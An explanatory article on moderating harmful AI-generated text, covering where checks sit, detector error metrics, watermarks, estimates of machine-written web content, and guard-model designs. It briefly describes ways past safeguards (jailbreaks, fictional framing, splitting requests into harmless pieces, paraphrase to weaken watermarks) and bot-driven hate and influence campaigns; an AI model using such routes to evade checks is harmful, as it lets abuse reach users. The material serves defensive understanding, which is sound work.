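# Moderating harmful AI-generated text on digital platforms

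## What harmful-text moderation is and where it takes place

Content moderation means finding online material that breaks the law or a site's rules and deciding what to do with it. Social networks, forums and comment sections have always needed some moderation, and most large sites now combine software, user complaints and paid human moderators. The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its final text, from the Council of the European Union, defines moderation as anything a service does, by hand or by machine, to detect and deal with illegal content or content that conflicts with its terms and conditions. A service can remove a post, demote it so that fewer people see it, stop it from earning money, or suspend the account behind it.

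Language models have added to the text that needs moderating. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then generates new text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People read the output either in the chatbot's own window or on sites where somebody has pasted it. The practical work of moderation is similar in both places, but the Act's definition covers content "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users, so it fits the pasted text much better than the chatbot's reply.

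Harmful text is text that a stated policy or law forbids or restricts, such as hate speech, threats or encouragement of self-harm. The definition depends on the policy because policy writers draw the line in different places. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, compares definitions from companies and academics. According to its summary, Meta's wording on hostile attacks lists race, national origin, caste, disability, gender identity and severe illness, while X's includes age and sexual orientation among its grounds. A post that calls everyone over seventy a parasite would fall under X's wording, but a moderator applying Meta's would have to argue that it was covered. Google's Jigsaw unit used a broader test for toxic remarks, whether they are disrespectful enough to drive people out of a conversation. Under that test, the post would probably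 count as toxic whatever group it insulted.

Other categories depend on the policy just as much. "I'll kill you if you're late again" breaks a rule against any statement of violent intent, but not one that covers only credible threats. A diary entry about the author's past self-harm may be welcome on a recovery forum but against the rules on a network for teenagers. Nearly every policy forbids sexual content involving minors, but platforms still have to decide whether to allow an adult's memoir of childhood abuse, which a ban on the whole subject would cover. A fake bank message asking for a passcode is fraud when sent to a customer, but teaching material in a security course.

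A detector, meaning any automatic system that judges whether a text is harmful, can therefore be right or wrong only relative to some policy. Two detectors that disagree about a text may both be correct if they apply different policies.

### From training data to the reader's screen

Suppose a man wants a chatbot to write a post urging his neighbours to attack a refugee hostel. Several people and programs have a chance to stop the post.

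Developers can filter training data long before a user types anything. They train models largely on text from the web, and a detector can score each document so that they can drop the worst. The training data affects what a model writes. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from the far-right board 4chan, to Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Gahntz (2023), in *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here*, called it effectively a "hate generation engine". Hugging Face eventually blocked the download, which shows that moderation can also take place where models are hosted. Moderation by hosts matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can copy, because a person who runs such a model on their own computer avoids the developer's later checks.

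If the man uses a commercial chatbot, the developer can check his prompt, the request he types, before the model starts to write. Prompt checks that look for single words are crude. Midjourney, an image generator, tried to prevent sexualised pictures by banning a list of terms for the human reproductive system, and a user who typed "cervix" got no image. Prompt checks can also miss disguised requests. The man can say the post is for a character in a novel, or use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards.

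The next place to moderate is the model's answer. Some of this happens inside the model, which developers train to refuse certain requests; Gahntz describes human moderators training ChatGPT to avoid hateful language. A separate detector can then score any answer the model writes, and the developer can withhold it. Checking the answer has an advantage because the call to violence has to appear in the text however the man phrased his request, unless he asks for it in harmless-looking pieces and joins them himself.

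Account review examines a user's activity over time. Thirty questions about a hostel in one week may reveal an intent that a single question would leave unclear. Gahntz reported that OpenAI's usage policy provided for suspending accounts that used its models for violent content, malware or fraud.

Suppose the text gets through and he copies it to a neighbourhood group on a social network. The network can run its own check before or just after the post appears. If that check misses the post, a member of the group can still report it, which puts it in a queue for a moderator. By then people have read the post, so a report can only limit the damage. But the person reporting may have information that the network's software lacks, for instance that the hostel exists and is two streets away. Under the Digital Services Act, the company's liability for illegal content depends on whether it knows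 about the content, and a report can give it that knowledge.

Developer-side moderation is the set of checks that the company operating a language model runs on prompts, answers and accounts. Platform-side moderation is the set of checks a site runs on what appears there, whether a person or a model wrote it. The developer has the prompt and the conversation around it, but normally does not know where the text went. The platform has the post, the account's history and the replies, but not the prompt.

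A company that builds a chatbot into its social network is responsible for both the chatbot's replies and what users send each other. Snapchat, for example, put a chatbot called My AI in its messaging app and added its own safety precautions after the launch. If such a company uses another firm's model, that firm may also run checks, but the company can hardly treat the chatbot's harmful replies as someone else's content.

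### Counting a detector's mistakes

All of these checks make errors, which can be measured in a few standard ways. Suppose a site runs a detector on 100 comments that careful moderators have already labeled harmful or harmless under the site's policy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 8 of 12, or 67 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 4 of 90, or 4.4 percent. A low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision. This detector flags fewer than one in twenty harmless comments, yet a third of the comments it sends to moderators are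 harmless. If fewer than one in ten texts were harmful, precision would be even lower at the same recall and false positive rate.

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be 10 percent and its F1 would be 0.18. Accuracy is a poorer guide because a program that never flagged anything would still label about 90 of every 100 comments correctly, compared with about 94 for the detector in the table.

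Most detectors produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the site treats a text as harmful. If the site lowers the threshold, the detector might catch 9 of the 10 harmful comments but also flag 11 harmless ones. Recall rises to 90 percent, precision falls to 45 percent and the false positive rate rises to 12 percent. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. The right threshold depends on how the site responds to a flag. A site that shows a helpline number can tolerate more false alarms than one that closes the account.

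### Whether a text is harmful and whether a machine wrote it

Origin detection means deciding whether a machine wrote a text. It is different from harm detection, although both produce flags and scores and people often confuse them. The two main techniques for origin detection are AI-text detectors and watermarks.

AI-text detectors work on ordinary text, without help from the company whose model may have written it. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose predictable words. The best detectors are now very good at identifying text written entirely by AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose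 Google model given a simple prompt, each caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written documents, and Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote the prose, the strongest general-purpose models detected the AI's involvement only about 80 percent of the time.

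That mixed case explains much of the apparent contradiction in the evidence. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions reduce human abstracts to key points and write them out again. An earlier version of Pangram, since retired, flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8 percent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A flag from such a tool therefore deserves considerable trust, but the lack of one deserves much less, particularly after a new model has come out. Error rates also depend on how people read intermediate verdicts. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the false positive rate of GPTZero, another commercial tool, rose about tenfold on essays from before ChatGPT when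 "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts counted as AI. The documents in the test by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, far longer than a two-line comment under a video.

A watermark is a signal that the developer builds into the text while the model writes. At each step the model has a list of possible next words, and where several would do, a random number determines which one it uses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of cold weather that could equally be "overcast" or "grey". With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. Anthropic based its version on Google's SynthID-Text, which draws several candidate words from the model's list, computes a value for each from the key and the preceding words, and runs a knockout tournament in which the word with the higher value advances. Readers don't notice the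 watermark, but anyone with the key can recompute the values for the finished text. If their average is higher than chance would produce, the model probably helped write it.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark what their systems generate, and watermarks have spread quickly as a result. Their reliability depends heavily on the length of the text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, with the detection threshold set at a 1 percent false positive rate. The check found the mark in 39 percent of prose passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words, longer than a great many posts) and in 56 to 59 percent of passages of 400 tokens. On computer code, which often leaves little choice of next word, the check did little better than chance. These figures may not hold for the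 systems Google and Anthropic actually run, which outsiders could not test; Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a checking tool open only to selected organisations. Paraphrase weakens the mark, and one company's key will not detect another company's mark.

Knowing whether a machine wrote a text does not settle whether a moderator should remove it. The call to attack the hostel breaks the same rule whether the man or a chatbot wrote it. Anthropic concedes that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press release drafted by a person and only translated by Claude could carry the watermark. According to the European Commission's *Recital 137*, a provider's compliance with the AI Act's transparency duties does not indicate that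 the output is lawful. Origin can still be useful evidence, for instance when a hundred new accounts post machine-written variations on one message, or when a site bans machine-written posts whatever they contain. But a site that judged harm by origin alone would remove a refugee's machine-translated request for help and leave up every threat that a person had typed by hand.

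## Counts of machine-written text and of the harm in it

Researchers can run an AI-text detector over a million posts and estimate how many are AI-written if they know how often it mistakes human text for AI text and the reverse. They do not need to know which posts it misclassified. Recent estimates of the AI-written share range from about 5 percent to about 50 percent, mostly because they measure different things.

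### Where the 16 percent figure comes from

*Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) cites an estimate that around 16 percent of the internet is AI-generated. The estimate comes from a page run by GPTZero, which sells an AI detector. Gilbert, who studies online communities and helps moderate AskHistorians, a history forum on Reddit, puts LinkedIn at up to 40 percent and Reddit and Wikipedia at about 5 percent.

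GPTZero's page shows a counter that changes daily. On one day it stood at 14.4 percent, which is the page's total of flagged texts (428,890) divided by its total of scanned texts (2,978,668). So "the internet" means the texts GPTZero happened to scan, and the company appears to have made no correction for error. The page also gives rates for five sites, from 39.5 percent on LinkedIn to 4.8 percent on Reddit. The Living Library's *The internet is filling up with AI* recorded the counter on another day at 16.0 percent, with Medium at 34.3 percent rather than 22.3. GPTZero also advertises with a countdown to the day when the whole internet will be AI, about five and a half years away if current growth rates continue.

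The Wikipedia figure must come from somewhere other than GPTZero, which lists Wikipedia among the sites it has yet to cover. Its source is almost certainly *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024), which reported that detectors flagged about 5 percent of newly created English articles. Most Wikipedia articles are much older, so the share for the whole encyclopedia should be lower.

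Even with a perfect detector, an average across several sites would depend on how much text came from each. The detector company Pangram collects data through a browser extension that scans the items its users scroll past. It flagged 13.8 percent of them overall, according to the blog post *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. LinkedIn supplied a third of the items but 62 percent of the flagged ones, as PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* reported. Those numbers imply a rate of roughly 26 percent on LinkedIn and 8 percent on the other four sites together. If LinkedIn had supplied a tenth of the items, the same rates would have produced an average of about 10 percent.

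### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

If recall and the false positive rate now refer to machine authorship instead of harm, then

flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

The formula comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and derived the formula to correct it.

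Suppose a detector flags 240 of 1,000 English web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that a free version of Pangram's detector had a false positive rate of 4.5 percent on English-only pages and a recall of about 72 percent on a standard set of machine-written texts. With those rates, the formula gives (0.24 − 0.045) ÷ (0.72 − 0.045) = 0.289, or 289 machine-written pages. The detector would catch 208 of those 289 and wrongly flag 32 of the 711 human pages, which adds up to 240. The raw count is too low because the 81 missed pages outnumber the 32 false alarms.

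The false positive rate matters far more when the flagged share is small. The table applies three false positive rates to GPTZero's figures for Reddit and LinkedIn, assuming for illustration that GPTZero's recall is also 72 percent. The lowest rate is the one in 10,000 that Pangram claims for its commercial detector, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. The middle rate is the roughly 1 percent that the Pew Research Center observed when it ran the free version on pages from before ChatGPT. The highest is the 4.5 percent from Visokay and colleagues.

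| Assumed false positive rate | Reddit (4.8% flagged) | LinkedIn (39.5% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6.7% | 54.9% |
| 1% | 5.4% | 54.2% |
| 4.5% | 0.4% | 51.9% |

The LinkedIn estimate is above half in every row. Reddit's share could be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 7 percent, so "about 5 percent" is much less certain than it looks. The LinkedIn estimate depends on recall instead, and would be 41 percent at 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate.

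Researchers usually measure false positives on text from before ChatGPT, because nearly every flag on such text must be a mistake. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested two methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. The detector Pangram flagged none. The other method, which estimates the machine-written share of a whole group of papers from their adjectives, attributed 13.1 percent of review papers and 1.9 percent of other papers to language models. Without a correction, this second method would have greatly exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of paper.

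Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a large labeled sample of recent machine-written web pages. Researchers have to take it from test collections, many of which contain text from 2023 models. Visokay and colleagues found a recall of only 36 percent on texts in languages other than English. If true recall on today's web is higher, their estimate of machine-written text in those languages is too high.

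### Web pages, new articles and posts

The best estimate for the web as a whole is that about 24 percent of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages, dating from 2019 to 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They corrected for detector errors, letting false positive rates vary with language, page length and type of site, and ran a second detector on English pages. Accounting for uncertainty about both false positives and false negatives gave a range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent. The share was about 33 percent on English-only pages, 17 percent on pages with no English, and 6 percent on American government and university sites. The overall share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from fewer than 5 a year over the previous two years.

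Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew essay, used the same archive and free detector but estimated that 10 percent of English pages were machine-written in July 2026, less than a third of the other study's English figure. Pew did not correct its count for detector errors, but that explains little of the gap. With a false positive rate of 1 percent and a recall of 72 percent, the corrected figure would be 12.7 percent. For the corrected figure to reach 33 percent, recall would have to be about 28 percent. Recall may well have been low, since Pew chose its threshold to match Pangram's commercial detector, and a stricter threshold would miss many pages that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up. The headline number depends heavily on whether such pages are counted, which is a matter of definition.

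The share also depends on the age of the pages. Among those published since ChatGPT's release, Pew's detector flagged more than a third. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive and found a similar share, about 35 percent of newly published websites by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* put the share of new English articles at 50 percent, roughly level since early 2025. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, counted only articles and listicles of at least 100 words, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Marketers produce those formats in bulk. The share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles stays level, because older pages are almost entirely human-written.

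None of these studies covers social media well, because crawlers cannot read posts behind a login and detectors need a fair amount of text. The most recent figures for posts come from Pangram's extension, which scanned about a million items between April and June 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reported that Pangram judged 30 percent of LinkedIn posts of 50 to 250 words and 41 percent of longer ones to be fully AI-generated. The figures were 9 and 29 percent on X, and 3 and 13 percent on Reddit, where 98 percent of replies were human. Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that the true rates are probably higher, because people who install a detector tend to avoid AI text. But they may also work in fields where AI text is unusually common, which would raise the measured rates.

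The main academic study of machine-written text on Reddit, *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), examined 9 million long comments from 51 large communities between 2022 and 2024. It counted a comment as machine-written only if its detector gave a score of 0.99 or higher. Such comments were rare overall but reached 8.5 percent in a forum for teenagers in February 2023. The forums on suicide and mental health had very few. The study left out short comments, which make up most comments on Reddit.

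### How much of the text is harmful

These counts did not measure hate, threats or encouragement of self-harm in the text. Dolezal and colleagues came closest to measuring harm by checking factual accuracy, and found no significant link between the machine-written share of a month's new websites and the rate of false statements on them. With only 33 months of data, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Most false statements also break no rule.

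Topics give a rough idea of what machine-written text contains. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts. The fifth of authors who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6 percent of their posts, compared with 5.9 percent for the fifth who used it least. The heaviest AI users wrote more about jobs and technology, so much of the machine-written text on LinkedIn is probably harmless.

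Developers can count risky conversations directly because they hold the logs. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, its estimates were 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

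These are counts of users who may be in danger, not of harmful replies. The 0.15 percent includes someone who mentions a plan to die even if they get a helpline number and a sensible answer. OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and scored its newest version of GPT-5 as behaving properly in 91 percent of them, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The remaining 9 percent can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. Small detection errors can also distort rates this low. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 2,000 would produce a figure of 0.05 percent even if no user had ever mentioned suicide.

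The evidence of harm on platforms consists mostly of individual operations. In an early one, in 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model called GPT-4chan on posts from a 4chan board, then used bots to post its output there. The bots wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, which he said was more than a tenth of the board's traffic. Some users grew suspicious, partly because one poster with a Seychelles flag seemed to post at all hours. Kilcher showed that one person could flood a forum with hateful text at almost no cost. But the board was already full of such text, and nobody measured whether the bots' posts left its readers worse off.

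Influence campaigns try to reach people who are not already convinced, so the size of their audience helps measure their harm. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for campaigns that provoke a policy response or violence.

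Two campaigns that OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 did somewhat better, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches on its own models, so its reports would miss an operator running an open-weight model on a private computer.

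### Whether more text means more harm

The argument for worrying about volume is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose a site's moderators can check 1,000 reports a day and receive 900. If reports double to 1,800, the backlog grows by 800 a day, and harmful posts stay up longer even if the share of posts that are harmful has not changed. Dhamani and Engler, in *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier*, argued that language models lower the cost of propaganda and open it to people who lack the skill or the language to write it themselves. They also pointed out that the same models make better detectors, so a site's capacity may grow along with its workload.

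In October 2025 arXiv, a site where scientists post papers, stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science. It blamed a surge of machine-written ones, which its volunteer moderators had to check. Elazar and Antoniak found that reviews were more likely to be machine-written, at 21.4 percent after correction against 14.0 percent for other papers. But there were almost six times as many machine-written papers of other kinds, so the ban left most of the problem in place while shutting out many human authors. Gilbert explained that the speed of chatbots can also do damage on Reddit. Early answers there collect more votes and the site then promotes them, so a chatbot's instant reply can bury an expert's answer that took an afternoon to write.

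Sceptics reply that text must be read to do harm, and that more text does not bring more readers. Where the text appears gives this some support. Visokay and colleagues estimate that nearly four-fifths of the growth since December 2021 came from the least-linked sites, such as those of a dog-walking service and a roofing contractor. About 12 percent of pages on the most-linked sites contained machine-written text, compared with about 28 percent on the least-linked. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but a page that nobody links to probably has few visitors.

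People do read machine-written posts on social media. Comparing posts by the same author, Wu and colleagues found that reactions and comments rose by 1.5 percent for each 0.1 increase in a post's score from an AI-text detector, on a scale of 0 to 1. Differences in style and format, mainly greater length and fewer links, accounted for 92 percent of the association, so a longer human post might have drawn just as many reactions and comments. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments on Reddit got about as many votes as human ones, and sometimes more.

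The sceptics' argument applies better to propaganda. The Iranian operators could generate as many comments as they liked, but hardly anyone noticed them, whereas their articles appeared in outlets that already had readers. The Russian operation depended on a front organisation and forged documents. Both operations were limited by distribution, which ChatGPT did not provide. The argument hardly applies to arXiv's moderators or Gilbert's, who have to deal with a machine-written text whether or not anyone else would have read it.

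A chatbot's reply goes straight to the person who asked, usually in private, where no other user can report it. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT, the number who receive a harmful answer depends on how often the model writes one and how often a detector stops it.

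## How harmful-text detectors work

Detectors differ most in how they get the rule about what counts as harm. Older designs infer it from training examples that people have labelled. Newer designs receive a list of forbidden categories, or a site's whole written policy, along with each text. The choice matters most for messages that look harmful but are not. Suppose somebody posts this on a neighbourhood forum, with the slur spelled out: "A man on the bus called my sister a ——, and nobody said a word. People who talk like that should be ashamed." Most moderators would probably leave it up, but those on a children's site might not.

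### Encoder classifiers

An encoder classifier converts a text into a list of numbers (a vector), from which it computes a probability for each category of harm. Jigsaw's Perspective, which news sites and researchers have used for years to score comments, works this way. So do Detoxify, a free package that runs on a user's own computer, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an online service for developers.

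*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes Perspective's model. The model's input is the text's raw bytes, the codes in which computers store characters. Many other models first cut a text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which works badly on misspellings, emoji and disguised insults such as "1d10t". Perspective's model instead learns how to divide up text, by weighting each block size from one to four bytes at each position and blending the blocks. A transformer, the kind of network that chatbots also use, then processes the result in 24 layers. In each layer, the numbers at each position change in response to the numbers at the others, so "sick" can end up with different numbers in "sick child" and "sick joke". After the last layer, the 512 numbers at the first position serve as the vector for the whole comment.

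To get a score, the model multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results to get a total, z, and puts z through the sigmoid function:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −3 gives 0.05. Each category has its own weights and its own total, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. A threat that contains a slur can score high for both hate and violence.

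Training sets the weights by penalizing bad scores on labeled examples. For a score p, the penalty is −ln(p) if annotators called the text harmful and −ln(1 − p) if they called it harmless. The penalty for a score of 0.9 is about 0.1 on a harmful comment and 2.3 on a harmless one. Perspective's model first learned general language patterns by filling gaps in web pages and in a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then trained it on 38 million records, including translations, with toxicity labels from human annotators.

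Harmful text is so rare in ordinary traffic that random sampling finds very few examples to train a detector on. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of OpenAI's moderation endpoint that the company has since replaced. Only 0.04 percent of the prompts the team sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats. The team therefore also gave annotators prompts that the current model scored as likely to be harmful and those with scores closest to 0.5, retrained the model on the new labels, and repeated the process. This found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling. For the rarest categories, the team had GPT-3, an early language model, write examples, such as a teenager's forum post about a friend who had cut herself.

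A classifier that learns only from examples can pick up the wrong pattern. An early version of OpenAI's model rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, presumably because words for that group had appeared mostly in abusive examples. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 made-up sentences, some applying insults to groups of people and others applying the same insults to objects, such as a black blanket. To classify these correctly, the model had to consider the insult and its target together, and it became better at detecting hate in general.

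OpenAI's labeling rules allowed posts like the one about the bus, which quote hateful words in order to comment on them. But the classifier got only the resulting labels, not the rules. The slur will raise z, and the words around it will lower z only if the training data contained enough quoted slurs. If z is 0.4, the score is 0.60, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would take the post down and a site with a threshold of 0.7 would leave it up. Neither site can add an exception for quotation to the classifier. The second site will also leave up any real abuse that scores 0.60, and the only other remedy is to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

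The advantage of encoder classifiers is speed, because one pass through a fairly small network produces every score. Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained further to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Like other language models, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, instead of having a separate output for each category. Its developers design the prompt so that the next token is the verdict.

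*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, established a format that later guard models have largely kept. The prompt has four parts: an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of harms with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The first line of output must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the numbers of the violated categories. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard should label the user's message safe and the chatbot's reply unsafe, under criminal planning. Tools built for comment sections, such as Perspective, do not distinguish between users and chatbots.

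"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard, so software can read a score from the probabilities before the guard has written anything. Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.62 and "safe" 0.36, with 0.02 left for all other tokens. The share for "unsafe" is 0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.36) = 0.63, and a site can apply a threshold to that number exactly as it would with an encoder's. Google's ShieldGemma models put one policy at a time to the model as a yes-or-no question, where "Yes" means a violation. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes the version for images, gives the formula the series uses:

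score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) ÷ (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the natural logarithm of the token's probability. With T at 1 and α at 0, the formula reduces to the simple share above. If a model tends to give extreme probabilities, a developer can raise either setting to move its scores towards 0.5. With T at 2, for example, the 0.63 becomes 0.57.

Llama Guard needed little training data because its base model, Llama 2, had already learned English from the web. Meta's in-house testers labeled 13,997 prompts and responses, and three-quarters of them were used for training. Getting Llama Guard to use the list of harms, rather than memorize what Meta disliked, was harder. Inan and colleagues removed random categories from the list in some training examples. In others, they removed the category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering.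 A model that didn't use the list would get many of these examples wrong.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes detectors that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on about 1.19 million examples, many of them generated by language models. The team wrote matching pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that the detectors would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. Chatbots with safety training rarely produce harmful answers, so the team took those from base models, which lack that training. The team then combined votes from several Qwen models to label the examples, and checked this method against a small set labeled by people.

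Qwen3Guard's main innovation is a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. To find such texts, the team split the training data in half. It trained a strict guard and a lenient one on each half by varying the proportion of safe to unsafe examples, then ran both on the other half and labelled a text controversial if they disagreed. The finished guard writes a line such as "Safety: Controversial", which a short program can extract, as Qwen's sample code shows. The site treats controversial texts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

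Either guard could misjudge the post about the bus. Llama Guard's category for violence and hate includes statements that "contain slurs", which the post does. But the same sentence in the category's description also mentions hostility towards people because of who they are, which the post condemns. The score would depend on how Meta's testers had labeled similar cases. Qwen3Guard's list puts insults and offensive language under "unethical acts" and makes no exception for quotation. If the guard labeled the post controversial, only sites using loose mode would keep it. This gives sites a crude choice, because a site that switched to loose mode to keep quoted slurs would also keep borderline insults, which fall in the same category.

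Several guards from 2026 produce their scores differently. The guard in *FlexGuard* (2026) writes a numeric risk score, so that a site can choose its own cut-off. This number is not a token probability, and how meaningful it is depends on the guard's training. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) attached a classifier to the internal vectors of the smallest Qwen3Guard, which is close to the encoder design but with a language model as the encoder. They trained it on 1,000 cases of harmful and harmless behaviour, each rewritten as a prompt, a response, a long conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions, because guards that work well on chats often fail on the same harm in another format.

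LLaDA-Guard, the detector in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), reverses the usual calculation. Most guards estimate how probable the label "unsafe" is, given the text. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text is, given each label:

score = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

One type of detector uses a model that has learned to fill in hidden words. It hides the message's words and compares how well the model can reconstruct them when the message is labeled "safe" and when it is labeled "unsafe". The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a score of 3 means that the text is about 20 times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe". If these probabilities were exactly right, no other test could catch more harmful texts at the same false positive rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). But the model only estimates the probabilities, so the lemma is a reason to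 try the method and does not guarantee that it beats other detectors.

### Policy-reading detectors

A policy-reading detector is a language model that takes in a written policy with each text and reasons about whether the text breaks it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the basic idea. The input, q, is an instruction, a policy and a piece of content joined together, and the detector estimates

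P(violation | q)

and compares it with a threshold. The policy is part of the input, just as the post is, so changing a sentence of the policy can change the result while every weight in the network stays the same.

The best-known example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in October 2025. If the neighbourhood forum uses the policy "Slurs aimed at a person or group break this rule. Quoting a slur to report or condemn it does not", the detector should pass the post about the bus. If a children's site uses the same detector with the rule "No slurs in any context, including quotation", the detector should flag the post. An encoder classifier would need relabeled data and retraining to switch rules.

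Llama Guard also lets users edit its list of harms, so it differs from policy-reading detectors partly in degree. But guard models depend heavily on the definitions in their training data, while a policy-reading detector has to apply new ones, which requires a different kind of training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It trained the model to apply policies to texts, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched that of human experts.

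*YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, used at Alibaba. A large language model took a text with a known label and wrote new rules, some that kept the label and some that reversed it. For a harmless text, it might write a rule banning that kind of text. The model then judged the text again under the new rules, and another model threw out inconsistent results. A text that was safe under the standard rules could now also appear in training as unsafe under new ones, so the detector could get both versions right only by using the rules it was given.

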